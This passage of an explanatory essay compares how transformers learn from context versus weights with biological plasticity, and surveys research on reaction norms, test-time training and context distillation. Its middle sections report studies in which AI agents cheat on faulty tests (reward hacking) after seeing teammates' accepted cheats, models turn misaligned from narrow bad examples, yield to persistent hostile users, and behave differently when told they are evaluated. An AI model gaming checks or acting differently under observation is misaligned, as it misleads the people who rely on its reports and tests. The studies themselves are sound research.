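The model predicts that in-context learning would persist if μ were zero, because the slower strategy would then have no error left to reduce. Singh and colleagues looked for the source of that error in their data. An induction circuit had to match two different drawings of a character, whereas the later strategy matched a drawing to a label that never varied. When they therefore made the drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in 12-layer networks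 like those of 2023, although in networks of this size without the change it had only partly faded when the comparison ended.

### Stable tasks and reliable cues

In organisms, a changing environment and reliable cues favour plasticity. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same conditions predict how transformers learn, comparing in-context learning to plasticity and in-weights learning to evolution. They define environmental stability as how far the task stays the same from one prompt to the next during training, and cue reliability as how well a single prompt specifies the task.

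In one task, the network saw ten points from a sine wave and had to predict another. Adding noise to the points made the cues less reliable. The wave's height and phase, written together as θ, changed at each training step according to

θ_t = αθ_{t−1} + (1 − α)θ̃_t

where θ̃ is a new random draw. With α at 1 the wave never changes, and with α at 0 every step brings an unrelated one.

The other task used Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters from the earlier experiments. Each of its 1,623 characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt contained two labelled characters, one of which matched the character to be classified. The matching character's label was correct with probability ρ. At each training step, each hidden label stayed the same with probability γ, and stability was defined as α = 2γ − 1.

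The researchers then ran a conflict test with prompts based on an unrelated wave or set of labels. If E_context is the network's error when the prompt's task counts as correct, and E_weights its error when the current training task does, the preference score is

S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

A score S near 1 means that the network relies on the context, and a score near 0 means that it relies on its weights. If the error is 0.1 for the context and 0.9 for the weights, S is 0.9.

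They tested every combination of 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of reliability on each task, plus nine numbers of characters. They ran each of these 273 settings three times, training 819 four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps each.

On both tasks, the networks shifted sharply from in-context to in-weights learning as stability approached 1. When the task kept changing, they relied on the context if the cues were reliable. On the Omniglot task, reliability mattered more than stability whenever stability was below 0.95. One heading in the paper mistakenly reads "Stable environments favor ICL", the opposite of what the text and data show. Ku and colleagues corrected it in their conference slides.

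*Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of finetuning, supports the point about cues. It compared training with random examples in the context to training with examples similar to the query. In-context learning diminished quickly with random examples, and similar examples led to the least in-weights learning.

### Which strategy comes first

The networks shifted in opposite directions on the two tasks. With stable Omniglot labels, they relied on the context at first and gradually shifted to their weights. With sine waves of medium stability, they relied on their weights at first and came to rely on the context later.

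Ku and colleagues attribute the order to how hard each strategy is to learn. On Omniglot, attention can easily match a character to an example in the prompt, but memorising 1,623 labels takes a long time. On the sine waves, a network can easily approximate a single wave in its weights, but working out a new wave from ten points requires something like a regression algorithm. To measure the difficulty, the researchers trained networks in conditions where only one strategy was useful and added up the loss over the whole of training. The total was lower for in-context learning on Omniglot and for in-weights learning on the waves.

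This measure nearly restates the result, since a strategy that a network learns early will accumulate less loss. A better test is to make one strategy easier to learn and see whether the order changes. Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which makes memorising much easier, and kept stability at 0.999 and reliability at 0.95. The networks relied on the context throughout with 1,623 characters, but with 100 they started with a score below 0.2, meaning that they relied on their weights, and switched to the context later.

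This shows that the difficulty of memorising affects which strategy the networks learn first. It is weaker evidence about which strategy lasts, because even at a stability of 0.999 each label flips about once every 2,000 steps, or about 25 times in a run. Memorised labels therefore kept going out of date, which may be why the networks eventually switched to using the context.

### How far the biological parallel goes

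The earlier inequality for plasticity, q − p > c/b, accounts for the main results if q is the chance that the context leads to the right answer and p is the chance that the stored answer is right. Better cues raise q, and a more stable task raises p.

On Omniglot, the networks continued to rely on the context even when the cues were perfect and the labels never changed. This result doesn't fit, because q and p are then both 1, and the networks should not rely on plasticity if it has any drawback. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may hardly burden a transformer at all, or that memorising the labels may be too difficult.

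Ku's runs may also have been too short to show in-context learning fading. The 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues likewise combined perfect cues with fixed labels, and in-context learning began to fade only after more than 500,000 steps. Ku's runs lasted a tenth of that. The tasks differ in other ways, so someone would have to continue Ku's runs to find out whether it fades there too.

Ku and colleagues compare the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation. But Waddington's flies eventually needed no heat shock, whereas the two-layer network of 2025 still needed the right label in its context, although it had changed how it used the context. The processes also differ, since assimilation requires selection among many individuals while gradient descent adjusts one network. Ku and colleagues claim only that transformers and organisms adapt to the same features of their environments,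 not that they do so by the same mechanism.

They also leave open whether transformers show a Baldwin effect, in which early in-context learning would speed up later in-weights learning. The 2025 experiments showed the reverse, with the slower strategy helping the faster one. In-context learning may also hinder in-weights learning, because a network that already answers correctly from the context makes few errors, and errors drive changes to the weights. Baldwin's theory faced the same difficulty, because learning hides inborn differences from selection.

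### The same trade-off in people

Russin and colleagues based a theory of human learning on this suppression. With the usual loss, each training step raises the score of the correct answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives it. The increase is therefore 50 times as large when p is 0.5 as when the context has brought p to 0.99.

They trained transformers on many small tasks until the networks could learn new ones from examples, then continued training them on a new task by gradient descent. When they blocked attention to some of the examples in the context, the networks learned more slowly and made more errors, but afterwards retained more of the answers without any context. Earlier experiments had found the same in people, who learn more slowly when they have more to hold in working memory but retain more of it later.

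The theory also concerns the order of practice. In one earlier experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour determining one coordinate and the kind of animal the other. When related examples came in blocks, 47 of 58 people worked out the positions of new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random. Russin's networks also did better with blocks when they learned in context. If there was no simple rule, in-context learning failed and the errors changed the weights. Random order then worked better, because in blocked training each block overwrote what the network had learned from the one before.

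The networks did better with blocks because Russin and colleagues had trained them on tasks presented in blocks, so this part of the match with human results came partly from the training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 provide more persuasive evidence because they showed the same advantage without such training. The theory also predicts that people would do better with random order on a rotated version of the grid, where each coordinate depends on both colour and animal. The original experiment didn't include that condition.

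### Why a general method comes before memorising

A related puzzle arises when researchers draw all the training sequences from a fixed list of tasks. Suppose each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network has to predict the colour of the next ball. It could use the balls drawn so far to identify which known urn they came from, or it could count their colours, which also works for a new urn. Identifying the urn gives better predictions in training, yet networks often count colours early in training and start identifying the urn only later.

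Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They call the two methods the memorising and the generalising predictor, although both use the context. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^k ΔL − C

where ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, C a penalty for its greater complexity, and γ and k constants, with k below 1. The network's output should then be a mixture of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss outweighs the penalty.

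The switch comes when η is zero, which gives

N = (C / γΔL)^{1/k}

If k is ½, doubling the ratio in brackets makes the switch take four times as long to arrive. A longer list of tasks is more complex to store, so the time until the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks. The experiments mostly matched this prediction, but the two latest switches did not.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three parameters to 11 training runs in each setting. Their formula, which doesn't use the networks' weights, explained 97% of the variance in the outputs on linear regression and agreed with the networks' answers 92% of the time on a classification task. "Rational" here means that the behaviour is the best available given a bias towards simplicity, and doesn't imply deliberation. The account is less secure in how it measures complexity. The researchers estimated it by compressing computer code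 for each predictor, but a short program might still be hard to implement in a transformer.

Networks with wider MLP layers memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. But in the 2023 experiments, longer lists of activations helped preserve in-context learning. The two findings are compatible if MLP layers provide storage and the strategies compete for the activations.

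Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that such a switch doesn't require competing circuits. They studied kernel machines, which can't form circuits and make predictions by comparing a prompt with earlier prompts according to a fixed measure of similarity. Their theory, which matched experiments with up to 50,000 samples, predicts that as the amount of training data grows, these machines will also first solve new regression problems and then lose the ability. The general solution is approximately the memorising solution without its finer details, so a machine that is learning to memorise reaches the general solution first.

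Transience alone is therefore poor evidence of competition between circuits. This doesn't undermine the evidence for shared circuits in the two-layer transformer, where researchers exchanged the parts and saw the effects. Turnbull and Simon also tested their theory on transformers. Removing the finer statistical patterns among the training tasks, while keeping the number of tasks the same, substantially delayed memorising.

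A general method does not always fade, either. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each item depend only on the item before. With few chains the networks memorised them, and with more they generalised first and memorised later. The general method lasted longer as the number of chains increased, and the trend suggests that above some threshold it would last indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the network can't encode that many chains reliably, so it can't memorise them.

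### Conflict tests on language models

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran conflict tests on OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models with public copies from many points in training. The prompts contained texts with swapped labels, such as favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones labelled "positive". A model that learns from the context should label the next favourable review "negative".

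These models switched suddenly and repeatedly between following the context and following their usual associations, even after trillions of tokens, whereas the small transformers' reliance on the context rose and then gradually faded. On one set of film reviews, the small models consistently gave the usual labels, while the large ones often followed the context.

Another test had arithmetic questions whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a question whose answer broke the sequence. The OLMo3 model with 32 billion weights got 81% of these last questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Here both the sequence and the arithmetic were in the context, so the model was switching between two ways of using the context, continuing the sequence and doing the arithmetic.

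Accuracy with ordinary labels and questions stayed steady throughout, so standard tests would have missed the switches. Single updates didn't cause the switches, because one more training step hardly changed the results. Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training data determines which ones dominate. In a small preliminary experiment, they selected data that had favoured one behaviour earlier in training, and the model settled into that behaviour.

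At the same point in training, a model could follow the context on one set of texts and its weights on another. Across saved copies of the models, results on two standard sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43. Wen and colleagues think the longer reviews may be harder to relabel because they contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which the model already associates with the usual labels.

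## What the weights fix: behaviour as a function of context

Wen and colleagues found that whether a language model follows its context or its weights can depend on the text. Similarly, whether *Daphnia* grows a helmet depends on the water.

A network thus has a reaction norm too, a function from contexts to outputs. If w stands for the weights and c for the context, then

P(output) = f(w, c)

Training fixes the weights w, which leaves a function of the context alone, f(w, ·). This function maps each context to a probability distribution over outputs. A test runs the network on some contexts and counts the results, so it measures the function only at those contexts.

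### Two models and two contexts

Suppose a company is choosing between two models, A and B. Context 1 is an ordinary chat, and context 2 is a long job alongside other AI agents. The table gives invented rates of misbehaviour.

| Model | Context 1 | Context 2 | Test with 95% context 1 | Test with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 20.5% |
| B | 5% | 6% | 5.05% | 5.5% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by how often each context appears in the test. For A in the first test, it is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%. A looks safer in the first test and B in the second, although neither model has changed. The ranking flips when context 2 makes up about 10.5% of the test. Which model is safer therefore depends on where the company will use it.

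The average also doesn't show which contexts the failures occur in. In 1,000 runs of the first test, we would expect A to misbehave about 30 times, with 20 of those failures in the 50 runs in context 2.

Real differences can be larger than these. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models by having them choose between written options in 100 scenarios. One change to the context raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe choices from 0% to 98%, but raised GPT-5.4 nano's only from 4% to 7%.

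The curves can also have surprising shapes. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier of printer toner for an imaginary company. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. It chose one only 34% of the time when the prompt added a small and unlikely fine, but 100% of the time when the fine was large and likely. A comparison of only no fine and a large fine would have suggested that fines made no difference. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a small fine turns a prohibition into a price, as economists had found when a day-care centre began to fine parents for late pickups.

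Some of their models also switched rank from one prompt to another, as A and B do. With the command and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 100% of runs and Mistral Small in 84%. When the prompt called certification optional but a large fine likely, Grok complied in 68% and Mistral in 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so the first gap could be chance, but the second is probably real.

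### A teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that fixed weights can produce very different behaviour. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could fail the test, report the problem or cheat.

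Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents whose record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The comparison is between separate sessions, not the same agents before and after, but all the sessions used the same weights and the same rule.

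The records in that experiment came from live teammates, so some of the difference could be because some problems were easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. The table shows how many agents then cheated. Each figure is based on 78 agents.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
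| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Each row is part of a reaction norm. gpt-5.6-luna's 44% is much higher than its 7% when alone. In another experiment, most of this kind of difference came from one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-terra swap order between columns, though the gap between them in the first column could be due to chance.

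Not every model's behaviour changes sharply with context. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

A cheat in the record could affect agents by showing them a method that works or by implying that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record included one more line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it. Apparent permission therefore matters, but many agents copied the cheat without it.

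Even the choice of problem mattered. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that each saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, when nobody posted warnings, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to reach 30% of agents within four rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Vaid's agents copied the behaviour they saw, but examples of one kind of misconduct can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first found it in models finetuned on code with security flaws, but it can also happen in context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it questions on many subjects. They presented the same advice either as earlier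 answers in a pattern for the model to continue or as documents for it to consult.

With the documents, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. With the pattern, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. Removing the questions about money or physical risk hardly changed the result. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support after the pattern, but recommended learning the language gradually and meeting people after the documents.

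The harmful advice was necessary for misaligned answers but not sufficient. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the documents, misaligned answers to the financial version rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect when the documents contained sensible advice. So a description of the context has to include both its contents and how they are presented. The effect also depends on the weights, since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two versions.

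### Drift in long conversations

A context can also change how a model behaves without containing examples of the new behaviour. Developers train chatbots to play a consistent character, usually a helpful and fairly cautious assistant. Researchers call a gradual departure from that character persona drift. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

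In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the activations of three open models. They recorded the average activations when a model answered as itself and when it played other characters, such as a ghost or a bard. They used the difference between these averages as a direction for measuring how assistant-like each reply was. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant while they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature.

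The meaning of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the model may be responding afresh each time to a changing conversation.

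*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) gives contrary evidence. Models that at first refused harmful requests became much more likely to comply as a hostile user persisted, and their safe responses kept declining in conversations followed to a depth of 101. The paper suggests that earlier concessions stay in the context and make later ones more likely. The two studies measured different things, and the users in the second were trying to wear the model down, so both could be right about their own conversations. In either case the reply is a function of the whole context, and the studies disagree about which parts matter.

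Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied real programming sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. To do the same, a biologist would need genetically identical animals with the same upbringing. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model answered that it had no preferences after meaningless filler text, but named Python after a real session of the same length.

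On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Shuffled text and sessions from other projects had a similar effect, so the models were not responding to this particular session's history.

This and the finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Lu's team measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask models about themselves. A model could act like an ordinary assistant in the first context but not in the second.

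### What training explains

Training explains why a network has the function from contexts to behaviour that it has, and the context explains which point on that function somebody observed. The common claim that training gave a model some trait, such as honesty or a tendency to flatter, leaves out the context, just as "the trait this genotype produces" leaves out the environment. For example, training must explain why an accepted cheat affects gpt-5.6-luna so much more than Claude Opus 5.5, but the shared record explains why one luna agent cheated when another, with an empty record, didn't.

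To find out what training changed, researchers can hold the context fixed, including the model's own earlier replies. Suppose a finetuned model behaves better at the end of a frustrating conversation. Finetuning may have changed how it responds to frustration, or it may have made the model write more calmly at the start, so that it never reached the same situation. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) rules out the second explanation by giving the original model and several finetuned versions identical conversation histories, all written by the original. Every finetuned version misbehaved less than the original, one by 16.3 percentage points, so finetuning had changed the function from context to behaviour.

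Finetuning needn't change the function equally everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice. They then measured how far other prompts were from those examples, using the activations the prompts had produced before finetuning. The nearer a prompt was, the worse the finetuned model behaved, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They plotted averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the scatter between individual prompts. Still, the pattern didn't appear when they used a prompt to make a model play an evil character. Finetuning had changed the function most near its training data, whereas the prompt had changed only the function's input.

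Tests can miss a change of this kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. In one of those questions, the user was bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

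Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mixture of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, 25% were. The helpful conversations had prevented misalignment only in contexts unlike the flawed code, but a developer who used only the standard questions might conclude that they had prevented it altogether.

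*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even training on examples of good behaviour can lead a model to repeat that behaviour in situations where it is wrong.

### Erasing a context

One limit of the comparison with reaction norms is that an animal can rarely undo its development. A fly that emerges without its crossvein, for example, will never grow one. A network with fixed weights, however, starts again with each new context. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were given a new problem in the same conversation, with the record now empty. Of these agents, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

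Within a conversation, the effects can be harder to remove. Programs that run long sessions often replace older text with a summary to save space. Ding and colleagues found that this didn't reliably reset the drift. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role largely reset it, though control exchanges suggested that part of this effect came from the interruption rather than the reminder.

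Because the history in a context can be erased, it is also unusually easy to study. Researchers can delete one line and run the same network again, which is how Vaid isolated the effect of a label. They can't do the same with a gosling, because they can't remove the farmer's boots from its first day and see what it follows instead.

### Contexts that carry programs

The chemicals that *Daphnia* detects contain very little information and trigger one of a few body shapes that the animal's ancestors evolved. Even Mayr's open programs usually leave a particular gap for experience to fill, such as the image of a parent. A prompt, however, can contain the rules of a card game invented this morning, and a capable model may be able to play it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the context a "temporary programming" that guides behaviour.

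It is uncertain how much the context adds in such cases. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of context changed a model's activations in different ways. It suggests that models learn a set of mechanisms and that the context evokes a suitable one. This resembles the jukebox view of culture, in which the environment only selects among existing records. But a long enough list of instructions can combine simple mechanisms into a procedure that did not appear in training.

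The weights still fix the response to that list, but only as a computer's hardware fixes what it will do with any program. The hardware doesn't explain why the computer is playing chess. Similarly, the weights explain less about a particular behaviour when the context supplies more of the procedure.

### A function too large to map

Woltereck could plot the height of a water flea's head against the amount of food it got because that amount varies along a single scale. Contexts have no such scale, and there are far too many to list. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so there are more than 10^9,600 possible full-length contexts.

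Mapping the function would still be feasible if a few points revealed the rest, as they do for a smooth curve. Sometimes they help, as in Li's work on distance, but in other cases they don't. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how well models solved problems with and without earlier mistakes in the context. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between success in the two conditions was only about 0.1 to 0.2, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.5 to 0.7. Dubiński's team knew to try fishing trips because they had written the training data, but a developer with trillions of training tokens has no list of cues to test.

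A test also supplies its own context. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models used a more varied vocabulary when the prompt said that someone was evaluating them. This change is harmless, but if other behaviour changes in the same way, a test may measure behaviour in contexts that ordinary users never produce.

Testers can estimate a model's average behaviour over the contexts they expect. If they draw 3,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and find no misbehaviour, they can be about 95% confident that the average rate is below 0.1%. But if the model always misbehaves in one context that comes up once in 10,000 conversations, the test has about a 74% chance of missing it. In a service with a million conversations a day, that context would come up about a hundred times daily.

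## Models whose weights change in use, from 2024

Even an incomplete test of a language model stays informative as long as the weights don't change. If they change in use, the function from contexts to behaviour changes too, and the test may no longer apply. Researchers have built networks in which some weight-like numbers change with every token but return to their starting values for the next text. They have also built systems that keep the changes, so later users get a different model.

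### Gradient descent inside a layer

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token takes longer to process than the last. Recurrent layers avoid this by compressing the text into a memory of fixed size, but they tend to lose information when the text is long. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced that memory with a small model that learns by gradient descent as the text comes in. If W_t stands for the small model's weights after token t, and ℓ for its loss, then

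W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

This is the usual rule for training a network, applied to the text the user supplied. Sun and colleagues call the result a test-time training layer.

The small model also needs something to predict. From each token x_t, the layer computes three lists of numbers, k_t, v_t and q_t, much like the key, value and query in attention. The small model learns to predict v from k, and the layer then applies it to q to get its output. In the simplest version,

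ℓ(W; x_t) = (W k_t − v_t)² and output = W_t q_t

Suppose that each list is a single number, that W starts at 0 and that η is 0.1. The slope of the loss is 2(Wk − v)k. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first two steps are:

| Token | k | v | W before | Prediction Wk | Slope | W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −12.8 | 1.68 |

If q is 3 for the second token, the layer outputs 1.68 × 3 = 5.04. Since each v is twice its k, a fully trained model would output 6.

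The second slope would have been −16 if W had still been 0, but the first step had already removed some of the error. A layer could instead compute every slope from the starting weights. Sun and colleagues prove that, with starting weights of zero and the right step size, this is the same calculation as linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues had linked to gradient descent. In the example it would take W straight to 2, the perfect value. On real text it does worse. In a network with 125 million weights, updating the starting point for the slopes every 16 tokens, rather than using one starting point for all 2,048, cut the perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing between.)

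Ordinary training of the whole network is the outer loop. It determines how the layer computes k, v and q, and it can also set the starting weights W_0. The layer starts every text from the same W_0, and the later weights W_1, W_2 and so on are specific to that text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains W_0 to do well after its updates, as MAML does, rather than as if it would never change.

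Sun and colleagues tested networks with up to 1.3 billion weights. On texts of about 2,000 tokens, the simplest version did about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a leading recurrent network. On books, the new layers' predictions kept improving throughout a context of 32,000 tokens, while Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000. A version with a two-layer network as its memory made better use of long contexts, but it ran slowly because it had to move so much data in and out of the chip's memory.

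### Titans and Nested Learning

A steep slope means that the memory predicted a token badly. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat it as a measure of surprise, so surprising tokens change the memory most. But what follows a surprising event may be easy to predict and still worth remembering. Their rule therefore carries over part of the previous change, S:

S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

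M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t

M is the memory's weights, and μ is the share of the previous change that is carried over. This share can drop to near zero when the subject changes. In the example above, carrying over half of the first change would raise the second from 1.28 to 1.48. The full design also lets old contents decay, because the memory has a fixed size.

Titans combines this memory with attention to recent tokens. It outperformed transformers with the same attention window, roughly matched transformers that could attend to the whole text, and found hidden facts in texts of over two million tokens. However, the researchers published no code with the paper. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that several unclear design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

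*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) orders the parts of a model by how often they update. A part's frequency is the number of times it updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update on one piece of data. If two parts update equally often but one needs the other's result first, the one that supplies the result counts as faster. Parts with the same frequency that don't depend on each other share a level. When a transformer is in use, its attention has what Behrouz and colleagues label infinite frequency, while its MLP weights have a frequency of zero. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Their own design, Hope, adds memories that update at rates in between. The fast ones adapt quickly and soon forget, while the slow ones retain more. They call Hope's results on continual learning and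 long texts promising.

These levels are largely stipulated, unlike the gap between a gosling's learning and the evolution of geese. Once a model is divided into parts, anyone can count how often each part updates, but engineers choose those frequencies, and *Nested Learning* lists them as a design decision. Dividing the model into parts also takes interpretation. The paper treats momentum, the part of earlier updates that an optimizer carries forward, as a separate memory with its own learning problem, so adding momentum to ordinary training adds a level. Having its own learning problem is weak evidence that a level is a natural division, because one can find a suitable loss for any series of changes, as with the implicit updates of Dherin and colleagues.

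Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the fast part of the model learns disappears with the context. They argue that training and use are separate because the model doesn't transfer what its fast levels learn to its slow ones. Other methods make that transfer.

### From the prompt to the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it behaved with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it for a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt worked, but it took up part of the context and added computation to every reply. Finetuning the model on the prompt wouldn't have had the same effect, because finetuning teaches a model to produce more text like the prompt, whereas prompting makes it produce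 text that would come after the prompt.

The method starts with two copies of one model. The teacher receives the prompt C and some text X, and the student receives only X. Training then adjusts the student's weights w, while the teacher's weights w₀ stay fixed, to reduce

loss = KL( p(X | C; w₀) ‖ p(X; w) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the prompt raises the probability of "please" from 10% to 60% at some point in a text, training pushes the student's probability towards 60% without the prompt.

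*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a version that needs less computation. The researchers ran a model with 52 billion weights on prompted texts, stored its 50 most probable tokens at each position, and trained models of several sizes to match them. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applied the method to step-by-step reasoning. The teacher worked through each problem before answering, and the student learned to give the final answer directly. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) used the method to teach a model new facts from raw documents.

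The student resembles Waddington's "high" flies, which no longer needed the heat shock. But Waddington selected among flies that already differed, while distillation starts from the altered behaviour and uses gradient descent to search for weights that reproduce it. This gives networks an approximate way to map from behaviour back to weights, the kind of reverse mapping that, as Turney explained, Lamarckian inheritance would need.

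In 2021, people wrote the prompt before anyone used the model, so distilling it was just another way to train the model. Distilling a context that had built up during use, for example from users' corrections, would have been different. The 2021 paper suggests distilling contexts repeatedly, which it compares to giving the model a long-term memory.

### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model write some of its own training data. In their system, SEAL, the model receives a passage and lists its implications, which they call a self-edit. Gradient descent then trains the model on the passage and the self-edit. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

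| Training data | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL had learned to write better implications through reinforcement learning. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the researchers trained separate copies of the model on each. They then trained the model to write more like the self-edit that had led to the best answers, and repeated the process once. This helped, but changing the instructions helped as much. When the researchers asked the original model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4%, and reinforcement learning raised this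 to 55.6%.

The researchers also let a small model choose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, which they had picked because a model of this size could solve them with suitable training.

During the reinforcement learning, the researchers discarded every copy they had trained on a self-edit, so the model mainly kept the skill of writing useful self-edits, not the facts the copies had learned. This is close to Baldwin's account of inheritance. In another experiment, the researchers kept each change and applied the next one on top of it, which is closer to Lamarck's account. As the model learned eight passages in turn, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this decline to SEAL's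 lack of a check on new edits, and adds one that can reject an edit or reduce its size.

### Forgetting

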